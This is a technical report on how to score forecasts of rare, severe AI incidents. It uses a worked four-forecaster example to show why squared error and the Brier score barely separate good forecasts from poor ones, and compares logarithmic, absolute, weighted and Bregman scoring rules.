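# Scoring forecasts of rare, severe AI incidents: why mean squared error fails and what to use instead

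## What is being forecast, and what makes an accuracy measure good?

Forecasts of AI incidents predict how often AI systems will do harm and how large the harm will be. Each forecast is a probability, a number of cases or a sum of money. Evaluators later use a formula to turn each forecast and its outcome into a penalty, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty ranks first.

Squared error is the square of the difference between forecast and outcome. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) surveyed the 2008 volumes of leading journals and found it was the most popular measure in academia. In *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 of the 63 papers that scored forecasts used it. Squared error works poorly for events that almost never happen but do great harm when they do, because it can give nearly the same score to two forecasts that differ tenfold.

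### What counts as an incident

Two public records supply much of the working vocabulary, and they differ on a point that matters to forecasters. The first is the AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played an important part. A system meets that test if the same harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. Near harm requires an outside intervention, such as a nearby worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously. It usually doesn't include cases where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

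The second record is kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which finds its cases in news reports. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an "AI hazard".

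So the case where the worker cuts the power is an incident in one record and a hazard in the other, and the question "will this system have an incident next year?" can resolve yes or no depending on which record is used. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions across databases and laws and finds the same split between realised harm and near misses. It also lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Both records are also incomplete.

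*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the paper behind the OECD's terms, grades incidents by severity. A serious incident kills someone or does another kind of serious harm that the paper lists. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The paper leaves each jurisdiction to set the exact threshold for "serious". California set a threshold of its own in SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most heavily trained AI models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property loss, through a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without human supervision (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In this report, "severe"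 means a loss on that scale.

"Rare" has no agreed number, and this report uses it for events with a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 100 or less, low enough that most systems would run for years without one. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, note that the literature has no unique definition of an extreme event, and follow the common practice of taking observations from the tails, the far ends of the range. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite a much stricter standard from US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 aircraft-years.

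### Four forecasters and four kinds of forecast

Suppose a deployed AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a $1 billion loss, and otherwise causes no loss. In practice nobody knows the true chance, but we fix it here so that we can say which forecasts are right. Four forecasters agree on the size of the loss but disagree about the chance. Multiplying each forecaster's chance by $1 billion gives their forecast of the expected loss, which is the average over many such years.

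| Forecaster | Chance of the loss in a year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million |
| Low | 1 in 10,000 | $0.1 million |
| High | 1 in 100 | $10 million |
| Never | Zero | Nothing |

Several parties need to know which of the four to trust. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months. It does not require them to give a probability. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates let decision makers compare a model's risk with thresholds set by regulators or developers. The right threshold depends on the consequences of acting and of failing to act. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident data. An insurer that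 used Low's figure to price this system would charge a tenth of what it should expect to pay out.

The forecasters could put their views in any of four forms. The simplest is a probability for a yes-or-no event, as in the table. A second is a count of how many events will occur. For 5,000 such systems, Accurate would expect five of these losses a year, Low one every two years and High fifty. Counts of real incidents need careful interpretation. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely the systems are used and how often each use does harm, so a forecaster can predict the count correctly and still misjudge the danger.

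An expected loss combines probability and size in one figure, which is convenient but hides how much each contributes. A system certain to do $1 million of damage every year has the same expected loss as the one in the example, yet few insurers would treat the two alike. Scoring an expected-loss forecast also requires a figure for the actual damage. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) requires a severity label in its template but leaves the amount of the loss optional.

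The fullest form of forecast is a distribution, which gives a probability to every possible size of loss. Murray and colleagues build one by splitting an attack scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a success. Experts give a range for each part, and a computer draws from those ranges many times to produce a distribution of total losses. We can then use that distribution to calculate the expected loss and the chance of exceeding any given sum.

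### Scoring rules, propriety and consistency

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probabilistic forecast and the actual outcome into a penalty, so lower is better. Some of the literature flips the sign, including a standard reference, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, where forecasters try to maximise their score. Three formulas carry most of the discussion:

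- **Squared error:** (x − y)², where x is a single-number forecast and y is what happened. Its average over many cases is the mean squared error.
- **Brier score:** (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This is squared error applied to a probability.
- **Logarithmic score:** −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not. For a numerical outcome such as a loss, it is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the observed value.

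The Brier score dates from 1950. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs. This property is now called propriety. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

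For example, suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance of happening. If she reports 30%, her Brier score will be 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, so her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she reports 20% instead, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.22, which is worse. The table repeats the calculation for other reports, for the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms), and for absolute error, the distance between p and y.

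| She reports | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.639 | 0.38 |
| 30% (her belief) | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.46 |

Her expected penalty under the first two measures is lowest when she reports her true belief. Under the Brier score, if she believes the probability is b and reports p, her expected penalty is b(1 − b) + (p − b)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals b. Her expected absolute error, however, keeps falling until she reports zero. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, sets as an exercise the general result that anyone who thinks an event less likely than not does best under absolute error by reporting a probability of zero. This would make absolute error unsuitable for rare incidents,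 since every forecaster would have a reason to report zero.

A forecaster asked only for a single "best guess" of a loss cannot tell whether to report the mean, the median or some other summary of the possible losses. A scoring function is consistent for a summary if reporting that summary gives the smallest expected penalty. As Lerch and colleagues explain, squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median.

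When losses are rare, the median and mean are far apart. In the running example, the median yearly loss is zero, because 999 years in 1,000 bring no loss, while the mean is $1 million. Under absolute error, Accurate's forecast of $1 million has an expected penalty of almost $2 million, while Never's forecast of zero has an expected penalty of $1 million. Absolute error therefore favors Never, even though Accurate's forecast matches the true mean.

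Gneiting also showed a worse forecaster beating a better one, in a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster, the statistician, knew how the simulation generated the prices and forecast the true mean each day. Another, the pessimist, forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97.

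Squared error is a legitimate measure for forecasts of expected losses, and the problems discussed later do not come from encouraging false reports. However, it uses only the mean of a forecast distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that squared error applied this way is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who predicts a certain loss of $1 million and one who predicts a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion will get identical penalties every year, whatever happens, because both forecasts have a mean of $1 million.

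### Three demands on a measure

An accuracy measure should at least reward honest reporting, which a proper scoring rule does. It should also give the better forecaster a better score on average. *Proper Scoring Rules* separates these two requirements with an example in which Alice and Babur both report their beliefs sincerely, but Alice believes the true probability and Babur believes some other number. Under a strictly proper rule, Alice receives the lower penalty in the long run, because reporting the true probability minimises the expected penalty.

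*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) describes a synthetic test of this second demand, using forecasters whose correct ranking was known in advance. Three of them made ideal use of their information, but each had a different amount of it. Two more, PessimisticPenny and OptimisticOmar, had as much information as the best of the three but misused it. The logarithmic score ranked all five correctly. So did the CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold of a numerical outcome. A third rule, which was not proper, ranked PessimisticPenny first.

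That guarantee applies only to a forecaster who gives the true probability. Normally all forecasters are wrong to some degree, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can then rank them differently, even with infinite data, and that this is unavoidable. For example, Never's probability is off by 0.001 and High's by 0.009, so Never gets the better Brier score on average. The logarithmic score gives Never an infinite penalty the first time the incident occurs, so High does better under that rule in the long run. Propriety cannot settle whether it is worse to overstate a danger tenfold or to rule it out altogether, because that is a judgement about consequences.

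Third, the measure must produce the right ranking from the data available. Long-run guarantees don't specify how much data is needed, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that with finite samples, strictly proper rules can rank the same models differently. In the running example, neither the Brier score nor the logarithmic score ranks Accurate first in any single year. In a year without an incident, both rank Never first, then Low, Accurate and High. In a year with one, both reverse that order.

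Accurate can beat Never only on average, over data that include quiet and disastrous years in roughly their true proportions. If we observe one system for ten years, there is a 99% chance that no incident occurs and Never gets a perfect score.

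## Why does squared error barely separate forecasts of rare, large losses?

Never's perfect score over ten quiet years is partly luck, and with enough data Accurate would come out ahead. But Accurate's expected squared error is only a tenth of a percent lower than Never's.

### The variance all four forecasters share

Call the year's loss Y, its true mean μ and the forecast x. The forecast error x − Y is the sum of (x − μ) and (μ − Y), so

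(x − Y)² = (x − μ)² + 2(x − μ)(μ − Y) + (μ − Y)².

Now average over many years. The middle term disappears, because Y equals μ on average, and (μ − Y)² averages to the variance of Y. This leaves

expected squared error = variance of the loss + (x − μ)².

Only (x − μ)² depends on the forecast. In the running example, the loss (in millions of dollars) is 1,000 with probability 0.001 and μ is 1, so the variance is 0.001 × 999² + 0.999 × 1² = 999.

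| Forecaster | Forecast, x | Variance of the loss | (x − μ)² | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 999 | 0 | 999 |
| Low | 0.1 | 999 | 0.81 | 999.81 |
| Never | 0 | 999 | 1 | 1,000 |
| High | 10 | 999 | 81 | 1,080 |

The scores are in squared millions of dollars. Many evaluators take the square root to get back to dollars, which gives $31.61 million for Accurate and $31.62 million for Never.

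The size of the loss doesn't affect the relative gap between these scores. If an incident has probability p and costs L, the variance is p(1 − p)L² and Never's extra penalty is p²L². The penalty divided by the variance is p/(1 − p), which is roughly p for rare incidents. Ruling out a 1-in-1,000 incident therefore raises the expected squared error by about 0.1%, whether the incident would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion. Ruling out a one-in-a-million incident raises it by about 0.0001%.

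Squared error also penalizes overestimates much more than underestimates that are wrong by the same factor. Low and High are both wrong by a factor of ten, but High's extra penalty is 100 times Low's, because squared error depends on the gap in dollars and a forecast that is too low can miss by at most μ. If one forecast is k times too high and another is k times too low, the ratio of their extra penalties is k². An evaluator who worries more about complacency than alarm would want the larger penalty to fall on the underestimate.

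All four forecasters give every system the same number, so none of them separates dangerous systems from safe ones. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits an average score into parts that show how much doing so would improve it. The score equals the uncertainty in the outcomes, minus discrimination (how much the forecasts reveal about which cases turn out badly), plus miscalibration. For squared error, the uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which is the same for every forecaster.

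Suppose one system in ten has a 1-in-100 chance of the $1 billion loss each year and the other nine have none, so the average expected loss is still $1 million. A forecaster who knew exactly which systems were dangerous would forecast $10 million for those and zero for the rest, and would have an expected squared error of 990 (in squared millions of dollars). Someone who forecast $1 million for every system would have an expected squared error of 999. Knowing exactly which systems are dangerous therefore reduces the error by less than 1%.

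### One incident against 1,999 quiet years

The shared variance looks like something an evaluator could simply subtract. Take two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, of the same loss y:

(x₁ − y)² − (x₂ − y)² = x₁² − x₂² − 2(x₁ − x₂)y.

The y² terms cancel, so the score difference is linear in y, but it can still vary widely because y can jump from zero to 1,000. For Accurate and Never, the difference is 1 − 2y. Never therefore scores better by 1 in every quiet year, while Accurate scores better by 1,999 in a year with an incident, which offsets Never's advantage from 1,999 quiet years.

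| Accurate's score minus that of | Quiet year | Year with an incident | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.99 | −1,799 | −0.81 | 57 |
| Never | +1 | −1,999 | −1 | 63 |
| High | −99 | +17,901 | −81 | 569 |

Negative numbers mean that Accurate did better. Accurate's average advantage over Never is 1, and the standard deviation of the yearly difference is 63 times that. Against High, the ratio is only about seven, but a single incident puts High so far ahead that Accurate needs 181 years without one to catch up.

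Squared error ranks these constant forecasts by how close they are to the average loss in the data. Accurate beats Never only if that average exceeds $0.5 million, halfway between their forecasts, which means more than one incident per 2,000 system-years. Accurate beats High only if the average is below $5.5 million, which means fewer than about one incident per 182 system-years. With 100 system-years of data, Accurate can't rank first, because Never wins if there are no incidents and High wins if there is at least one.

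Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, describe the same imbalance in testing. They imagine a self-driving car company for which one accident that is the car's fault outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. The decision to deploy then depends on accidents that almost no test mile contains. In their experiments with a simulated humanoid, random testing needed a median of 110,000 episodes to find one fall. In a related result, Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, finds that the effective sample size for forecasts of extreme quantiles is the number of outcomes that fall beyond a forecast, not the number of observations.

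Pooling systems makes the gap between the forecasters' scores much larger. Suppose they forecast the total loss across 5,000 such systems, and incidents strike independently. Accurate forecasts $5 billion and Never forecasts zero. Measured in squared millions of dollars, the variance of the total is about 5 million, 5,000 times as large as for one system, but Never's squared gap rises from 1 to 25 million. Never's expected score is therefore about six times Accurate's, compared with 0.1% higher for one system.

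Pooling the systems only changes the scale. The difference between Accurate's and Never's scores on the total is exactly 5,000 times the sum of their differences on the separate systems, so the same data produce the same winner with the same uncertainty. Noise in the score difference, rather than the small percentage gap, limits the comparison, and pooling doesn't reduce that noise relative to the difference.

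### When the size of the loss varies too

So far we have assumed that every incident costs exactly $1 billion. Real losses vary, and a common model for extreme ones is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss above y falls in proportion to y^−α. The smaller the shape parameter α, the heavier the tail. Only moments of order below α are finite (Hsu and Sabato, 2013, *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails*), so when α is between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the variance is infinite.

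Suppose the chance of an incident is still 1 in 1,000 and the average cost is still $1 billion, but the cost follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5. The smallest incident then costs $333 million, and one incident in a thousand costs more than $33 billion. The expected yearly loss is still $1 million, so Accurate's forecast is still correct. But the variance of the loss is now infinite, so every forecaster's expected squared error is infinite too.

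Accurate's expected score difference against Never is still 1 − 2μ = −1, because the difference depends on y and not on y². An evaluator should therefore average the differences rather than compare two separately averaged scores. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) points out that squaring a forecast error halves its tail index, the counterpart of α. Losses with an index of 3 have a finite variance, but each forecaster's squared errors have an index of 1.5, so their averages are unstable. The difference between the squared errors of two fixed forecasts keeps the index of 3.

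Real losses have a limit, but a very high limit barely helps separate the forecasts. If we cap the cost of an incident at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output, the variance is finite, at about 243,000, but Never's extra penalty is still about 1.

Averages of such data converge slowly. When the variance is finite, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data. With a tail index of 1.5, the error shrinks with the cube root, and the same reduction takes 1,000 times as much data. With an index of 1.2, it takes a million times as much.

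Standard statistical tests can hide this. The usual one, the Diebold–Mariano test, divides the average score difference by an estimate of its standard error. In simulations by Frederiksen and colleagues, a version of the test that should wrongly declare a difference 5% of the time did so up to 70% of the time, regardless of sample size. They also tested forecasts of exchange-rate risk in emerging markets. The standard test found one model better than all nine competitors, but a test built for heavy tails could not show that simple forecasts from a rolling window of past data were worse than any of the sophisticated ones. Those forecasts were quantiles, not means, but in both cases a few enormous score differences dominate the average.

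### Absolute, logarithmic and trimmed errors

Absolute error doesn't exaggerate the largest errors as squaring does, but it gives Never a better score than Accurate. In the original example, where every incident costs $1 billion, a forecast of x million has an expected absolute error of 1 + 0.998x million. This separates the forecasters well but ranks them in the wrong order, with Never first, followed by Low, Accurate and High. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) likewise warns that absolute error may select models that always predict zero when a series is mostly zeros, and recommends root mean squared error for such series.

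Pooling helps here if the systems fail independently. Across 5,000 such systems, the median number of incidents is five, so the median total loss is $5 billion and a forecast of zero no longer scores best. If all 5,000 systems ran the same model and failed together once in a thousand years, the median would be zero again.

A second repair is to compare logarithms, so that a tenfold error counts the same at any scale. Zero has no logarithm, so evaluators usually shift every loss and forecast by adding 1 before taking logs. The best report is then the number whose shifted log equals the average shifted log of the loss. If we count in millions of dollars, that average is 0.001 × log(1,001) = 0.0069, and the best report is about $6,900, although the true expected loss is $1 million. If we count in dollars, the best report is two cents. Accurate scores worse than Never in both cases, and the best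 report depends on the currency unit.

Percentage errors also fail because they divide by the actual loss, which is usually zero. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* describes a variant that uses an arctangent to avoid the division problem. However, it gives every nonzero forecast the maximum penalty when the actual value is zero, so Low and High would tie in every year without a loss.

Trimming discards the largest errors before averaging. In the running example, dropping the worst 1% of system-years would usually drop every incident and leave only incident-free years, which Never forecasts perfectly. The Huber loss keeps the large errors but limits their influence. It equals half the squared error for errors up to a chosen limit and grows linearly beyond it. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, says that Australia's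 Bureau of Meteorology uses the Huber loss to score several kinds of forecast, and that it is consistent for the "Huber mean", a summary that lies between the median and the mean.

For rare losses, the best report lies much too close to the median. With a limit of $100 million, the best report is about $0.1 million, which is Low's forecast. With a limit of $10 million, it falls to $0.01 million. To bring it back to $1 million, the evaluator has to raise the limit to $999 million, and at that level the limit has no effect.

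Hsu and Sabato study the median of means, which splits the data at random into groups, averages within each group and takes the median of those averages. For many problems this gives much stronger guarantees than a plain average, and it requires only a finite variance. When applied to score differences, though, it needs groups large enough to contain incidents. A group of fewer than about 690 system-years is more likely than not to contain no incidents, and in a group without incidents Never beats Accurate by 1. With groups that small, the median would usually favor Never.

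All these repairs reduce the influence of the rare large loss, which in this problem makes up the entire expected loss. They therefore also remove the quantity the evaluator wanted to know.

### Other scoring functions for the mean

Squared error is not the only scoring function that is consistent for the mean. Gneiting reviews a result that Savage published in 1971: under mild conditions, a scoring function is consistent for the mean if and only if it has the form

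S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is a convex function and φ′ is its slope. Statisticians call these Bregman functions. Setting φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Setting φ(x) = −log x gives y/x − log(y/x) − 1, which *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) calls QLIKE and describes as a regular choice for variance forecasts in finance.

Subtracting one forecaster's score from another's cancels φ(y) and leaves a constant plus y multiplied by φ′(x₂) − φ′(x₁). The score difference is therefore linear in the loss y for every function in the family, so if the loss has infinite variance, the score difference does too.

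When the variance is finite, we can also bound how much a better choice of φ could help. Suppose Accurate forecasts μ, a rival forecasts x, and the loss has standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of their score difference is |φ′(x) − φ′(μ)| × σ. Because the slope of a convex function never decreases, Accurate's average advantage is at most |φ′(x) − φ′(μ)| × |x − μ|. The ratio of the average advantage to the standard deviation is therefore at most |x − μ|/σ. Squared error achieves exactly half of that bound, so no other function in the family can more than double the ratio.

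| Scoring function | Low's extra penalty | High's extra penalty | Ratio, Accurate against Low | Ratio, Accurate against High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.81 | 81 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| y log(y/x) − y + x | 1.40 | 6.70 | 0.019 | 0.092 |
| QLIKE | 6.70 | 1.40 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Upper limit for any function | | | 0.028 | 0.28 |

(QLIKE requires positive losses. The comparison here leaves out −log y, which is the same for both forecasters, and QLIKE still has no finite score for Never.)

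Changing the scoring function changes which mistakes it penalizes most. Squared error ranks Low ahead of High, and QLIKE reverses that order. Experiments on language models show the same reversal. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways of estimating how often a random input makes a small model produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word). The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They rejected squared error because the most probable tokens would have dominated it, and instead used Itakura–Saito loss, an older name for the QLIKE formula.

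Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, later compared two estimators on the same data. One tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, but had the lower Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises underestimates severely. The other had less bias but more scatter, and its squared error between logarithms was lower for all three models. Parulekar and Liu then built a family of losses with an adjustable exponent. An exponent of 0 gives squared error, 2 gives Itakura–Saito loss, and about 1.5 penalises a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate equally. A small added constant keeps the penalty finite for an estimate of zero.

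These losses work well in that setting because the evaluators know the true probabilities. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on more than four billion random inputs, so they could compare each estimate with the true probability instead of a single yes-or-no outcome. Evaluators can't rerun a year of deployment, so for real incidents they see only y, and the noise in y affects the score again.

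### Reweighted losses and false alarms

Machine learning researchers see the same insensitivity when they train models with squared error. Rudy and Sapsis (2021), in *Output-weighted and relative entropy loss functions for deep learning precursors*, write mean squared error as an average over outcome values, each weighted by how often it occurs. A rare outcome has a tiny weight, so a model can miss it badly while barely increasing its average error. *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!* (2025) describes this problem in rainfall models. *Learning Response-Statistic Shifts and Parametric Roll Episodes from Wave--Vessel Time Series* (2026) reports that, for models of ships in waves, squared error usually gave the best average accuracy but could underrepresent rare large motions. The problem is worse when the training data contain no extreme events, and *Extreme Event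 Aware (η-) Learning* (2025) derives a condition under which a class of estimators must fail in that case.

The effect can be large in weather forecasting. Biegert and colleagues tested three AI models that predicted record-breaking heat 0.37 to 0.60 times as often as it occurred, and record-breaking wind 0.15 to 0.27 times as often. A conventional physics-based model predicted 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred and about the right number of wind records. Biegert and colleagues attribute the AI models' low counts to training on squared or absolute error. A good forecast of the mean should be less extreme than the outcomes, just as Accurate never forecasts a $1 billion year, so the low counts aren't necessarily a defect in the AI models.

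The usual remedy is to give rare outcomes more weight, but this changes which report scores best, by an amount that is easy to calculate from Gneiting's work. Multiplying squared error by a weight w(Y) that depends on the outcome moves the best report from the mean of Y to the mean of Y × w(Y) divided by the mean of w(Y). In the running example, weighting each outcome by the inverse of its frequency gives incidents about 1,000 times the weight of quiet years. The best report becomes $500 million a year, 500 times the true expected loss. Giving incidents even 6 times the weight of quiet years puts High ahead of Accurate.

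A modest weight distorts forecasts less. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) describes HRRRCast, a weather model whose training samples are more than 90% low-intensity events. Its developers raise the weight smoothly from about 1 for common events to 3 for rare, intense ones. They cap it there because unlimited weights can destabilise training or produce unrealistically strong forecasts. In the running example, a weight of 3 would move the best report to about $3 million.

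Rudy and Sapsis observed these false alarms when they trained neural networks to predict bursts of energy loss in a simulated turbulent flow and the drag on a square cylinder. They trained twenty networks for each loss function. Networks that minimised plain squared error underestimated the peaks. Networks that minimised the inverse-frequency version matched the peaks better but also predicted many that did not occur. In the turbulent flow, these false alarms appeared mainly at longer lead times, as the calculation above would suggest, because weighting distorts the best report only when the outcome is still uncertain.

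They then added a second weight, which is large when a network predicts a rare value but a common one occurs. This reduced the false alarms and brought the predicted frequency of extremes closer to their actual frequency, though errors on ordinary events remained higher than with plain squared error.

One of their results favors squared error. For the cylinder, they also measured how well each network's predictions separated extreme moments from calm ones when the alarm threshold for predictions could differ from the threshold that defined an extreme. The networks trained with plain squared error did best in nearly every case. These networks ranked the dangerous moments in roughly the right order but underestimated the peaks, so a user could still have relied on them by setting the alarm lower.

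## Does the logarithmic score separate small probabilities better than the Brier score?

The Brier score is squared error applied to a probability, so it has the same weakness. In the running example, multiplying each forecaster's expected Brier score by a million gives the expected squared errors found earlier.

The logarithmic score is the usual suggestion for rare events. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) cites its apparent greater sensitivity to probabilities close to zero or one as a reason to use it. It does spread the four forecasters' scores much further apart than the Brier score does. Whether it gives the better forecaster the better score more often depends on which forecaster is right and on which other questions are included in the average.

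### Absolute and relative errors

If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the forecast affects the expected Brier score only through (q − p)², so only the absolute gap matters. Forecasting 50.09% when the truth is 50% raises the expected score by the same amount as forecasting 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000, because both forecasts miss by 0.0009.

The expected logarithmic score is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). To see how it changes with the forecast, take its slope in q:

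−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The slope is zero when q equals p, negative below that point and positive above it, so the true probability gets the best expected score. When q is close to p, the denominator is nearly p(1 − p), and the slope grows in proportion to the gap. Adding up the slope between p and q gives

extra penalty ≈ (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)).

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) derives the same result from the curvature of the expected score. The logarithmic score therefore multiplies the squared gap by 2 when the true probability is 50% and by about 500 when it is 1 in 1,000, while the Brier score multiplies it by 1 at every probability.

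The approximation works only for small errors. If the truth is 1 in 1,000 and the forecast is 1.1 in 1,000, it gives an extra penalty of 5.0 millionths, compared with an exact value of 4.7 millionths. For tenfold errors, it makes Low's extra penalty about three and a half times too small and High's six times too large. A better approximation for rare events uses the ratio r = q/p. The extra logarithmic penalty is then close to p(r − 1 − log r), while the extra Brier penalty is p²(r − 1)².

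The exact figures for the four forecasters, all multiplied by a million, are:

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Extra Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic score | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 999 | 0 | 7,907 | 0 |
| Low | 999.81 | 0.81 | 9,310 | 1,403 |
| Never | 1,000 | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| High | 1,080 | 81 | 14,645 | 6,738 |

Low's Brier score is 0.08% worse than Accurate's, and Low's logarithmic score is 18% worse. For High the figures are 8% and 85%.

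The two rules also differ when a question has more than two possible answers, such as "no serious incident", "a serious incident" and "a disaster". The logarithmic score uses only the probability given to what happened, while the Brier score also depends on how the forecast divides the rest among the other outcomes. In MacKay's football example, one forecaster gave Brazil a 50% chance of winning, with 30% for a draw and 20% for a loss. Another gave 55%, 45% and zero. Brazil won, and the first forecaster got the better Brier score despite giving a win a lower probability. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) describes the logarithmic score as the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the actual outcome, although this distinction disappears for yes-or-no questions.

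Logarithmic penalties also add up along a chain of events. A forecaster might give an intrusion a 1-in-50 chance of happening and, if it happens, a 1-in-20 chance of causing the $1 billion loss. If both happen, the penalties for the two steps sum to the penalty for a single 1-in-1,000 forecast. This is convenient for risk models that split an attack into steps.

### Forecasts of zero

Under the Brier score, a forecast of zero has a better expected score than any forecast above twice the true probability p, because zero is closer to p. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. In the running example, Never's forecast of zero beats any forecast above 2 in 1,000.

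In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) argues against the score using almost the same numbers. If an event has a 1-in-1,000 chance, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson considers the zero forecast a failure and the 1-in-400 forecast a reasonably good attempt at a very small probability, and concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. He accepts that this is an appeal to intuition and that no proof can settle it. He also limits the argument to people who don't yet know which decisions they will base on the forecasts, since those who do know could compare the results of those decisions directly.

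The logarithmic score gives Never an infinite penalty once a disaster occurs, so in the long run Never scores worse than every forecaster who avoids certainty, including one who predicts a 99% chance of disaster every year.

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares two nonzero forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount, one too high and one too low. The Brier score gives both the same expected penalty, while the logarithmic score favors the one closer to 50%, which for a rare event is the overestimate. If the true probability is 0.001, forecasts of 0.0019 and 0.0001 both miss by 0.0009. Compared with forecasting the true probability, the overestimate adds 0.000259 to the expected logarithmic penalty and the underestimate adds 0.001403.

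If we measure the errors as ratios, the asymmetry runs the other way. High and Low are both wrong by a factor of ten, but High's extra penalty is almost five times Low's. To do as badly as High by underestimating, a forecaster would have to say about 1 in 2.3 million, which is 2,300 times too low. So the logarithmic score penalizes forecasters very heavily for ruling the incident out, but surprisingly lightly for almost ruling it out. It still penalizes underestimates more heavily than the Brier score does.

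### Why a wider gap is not better separation

Multiplying every Brier score by 1,000 would make the gaps between forecasters 1,000 times as wide without adding any information. How well a score separates forecasters depends on the size of the gap relative to its random variation, and the logarithmic score increases both.

If two forecasters each use a single probability for all systems, the difference between their total scores depends, under either rule, only on how many incidents occur. Each rule has one frequency of incidents at which the ranking reverses, and the rules rank the forecasters differently only when the observed frequency falls between these two thresholds.

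| Accurate against | Brier: ranking flips at | Logarithmic: ranking flips at | Brier: advantage ÷ standard deviation | Logarithmic: advantage ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.5 per 10,000 | 3.9 per 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Never | 5 per 10,000 | The first incident | 0.016 | Not finite |
| High | 55 per 10,000 | 39 per 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.092 |

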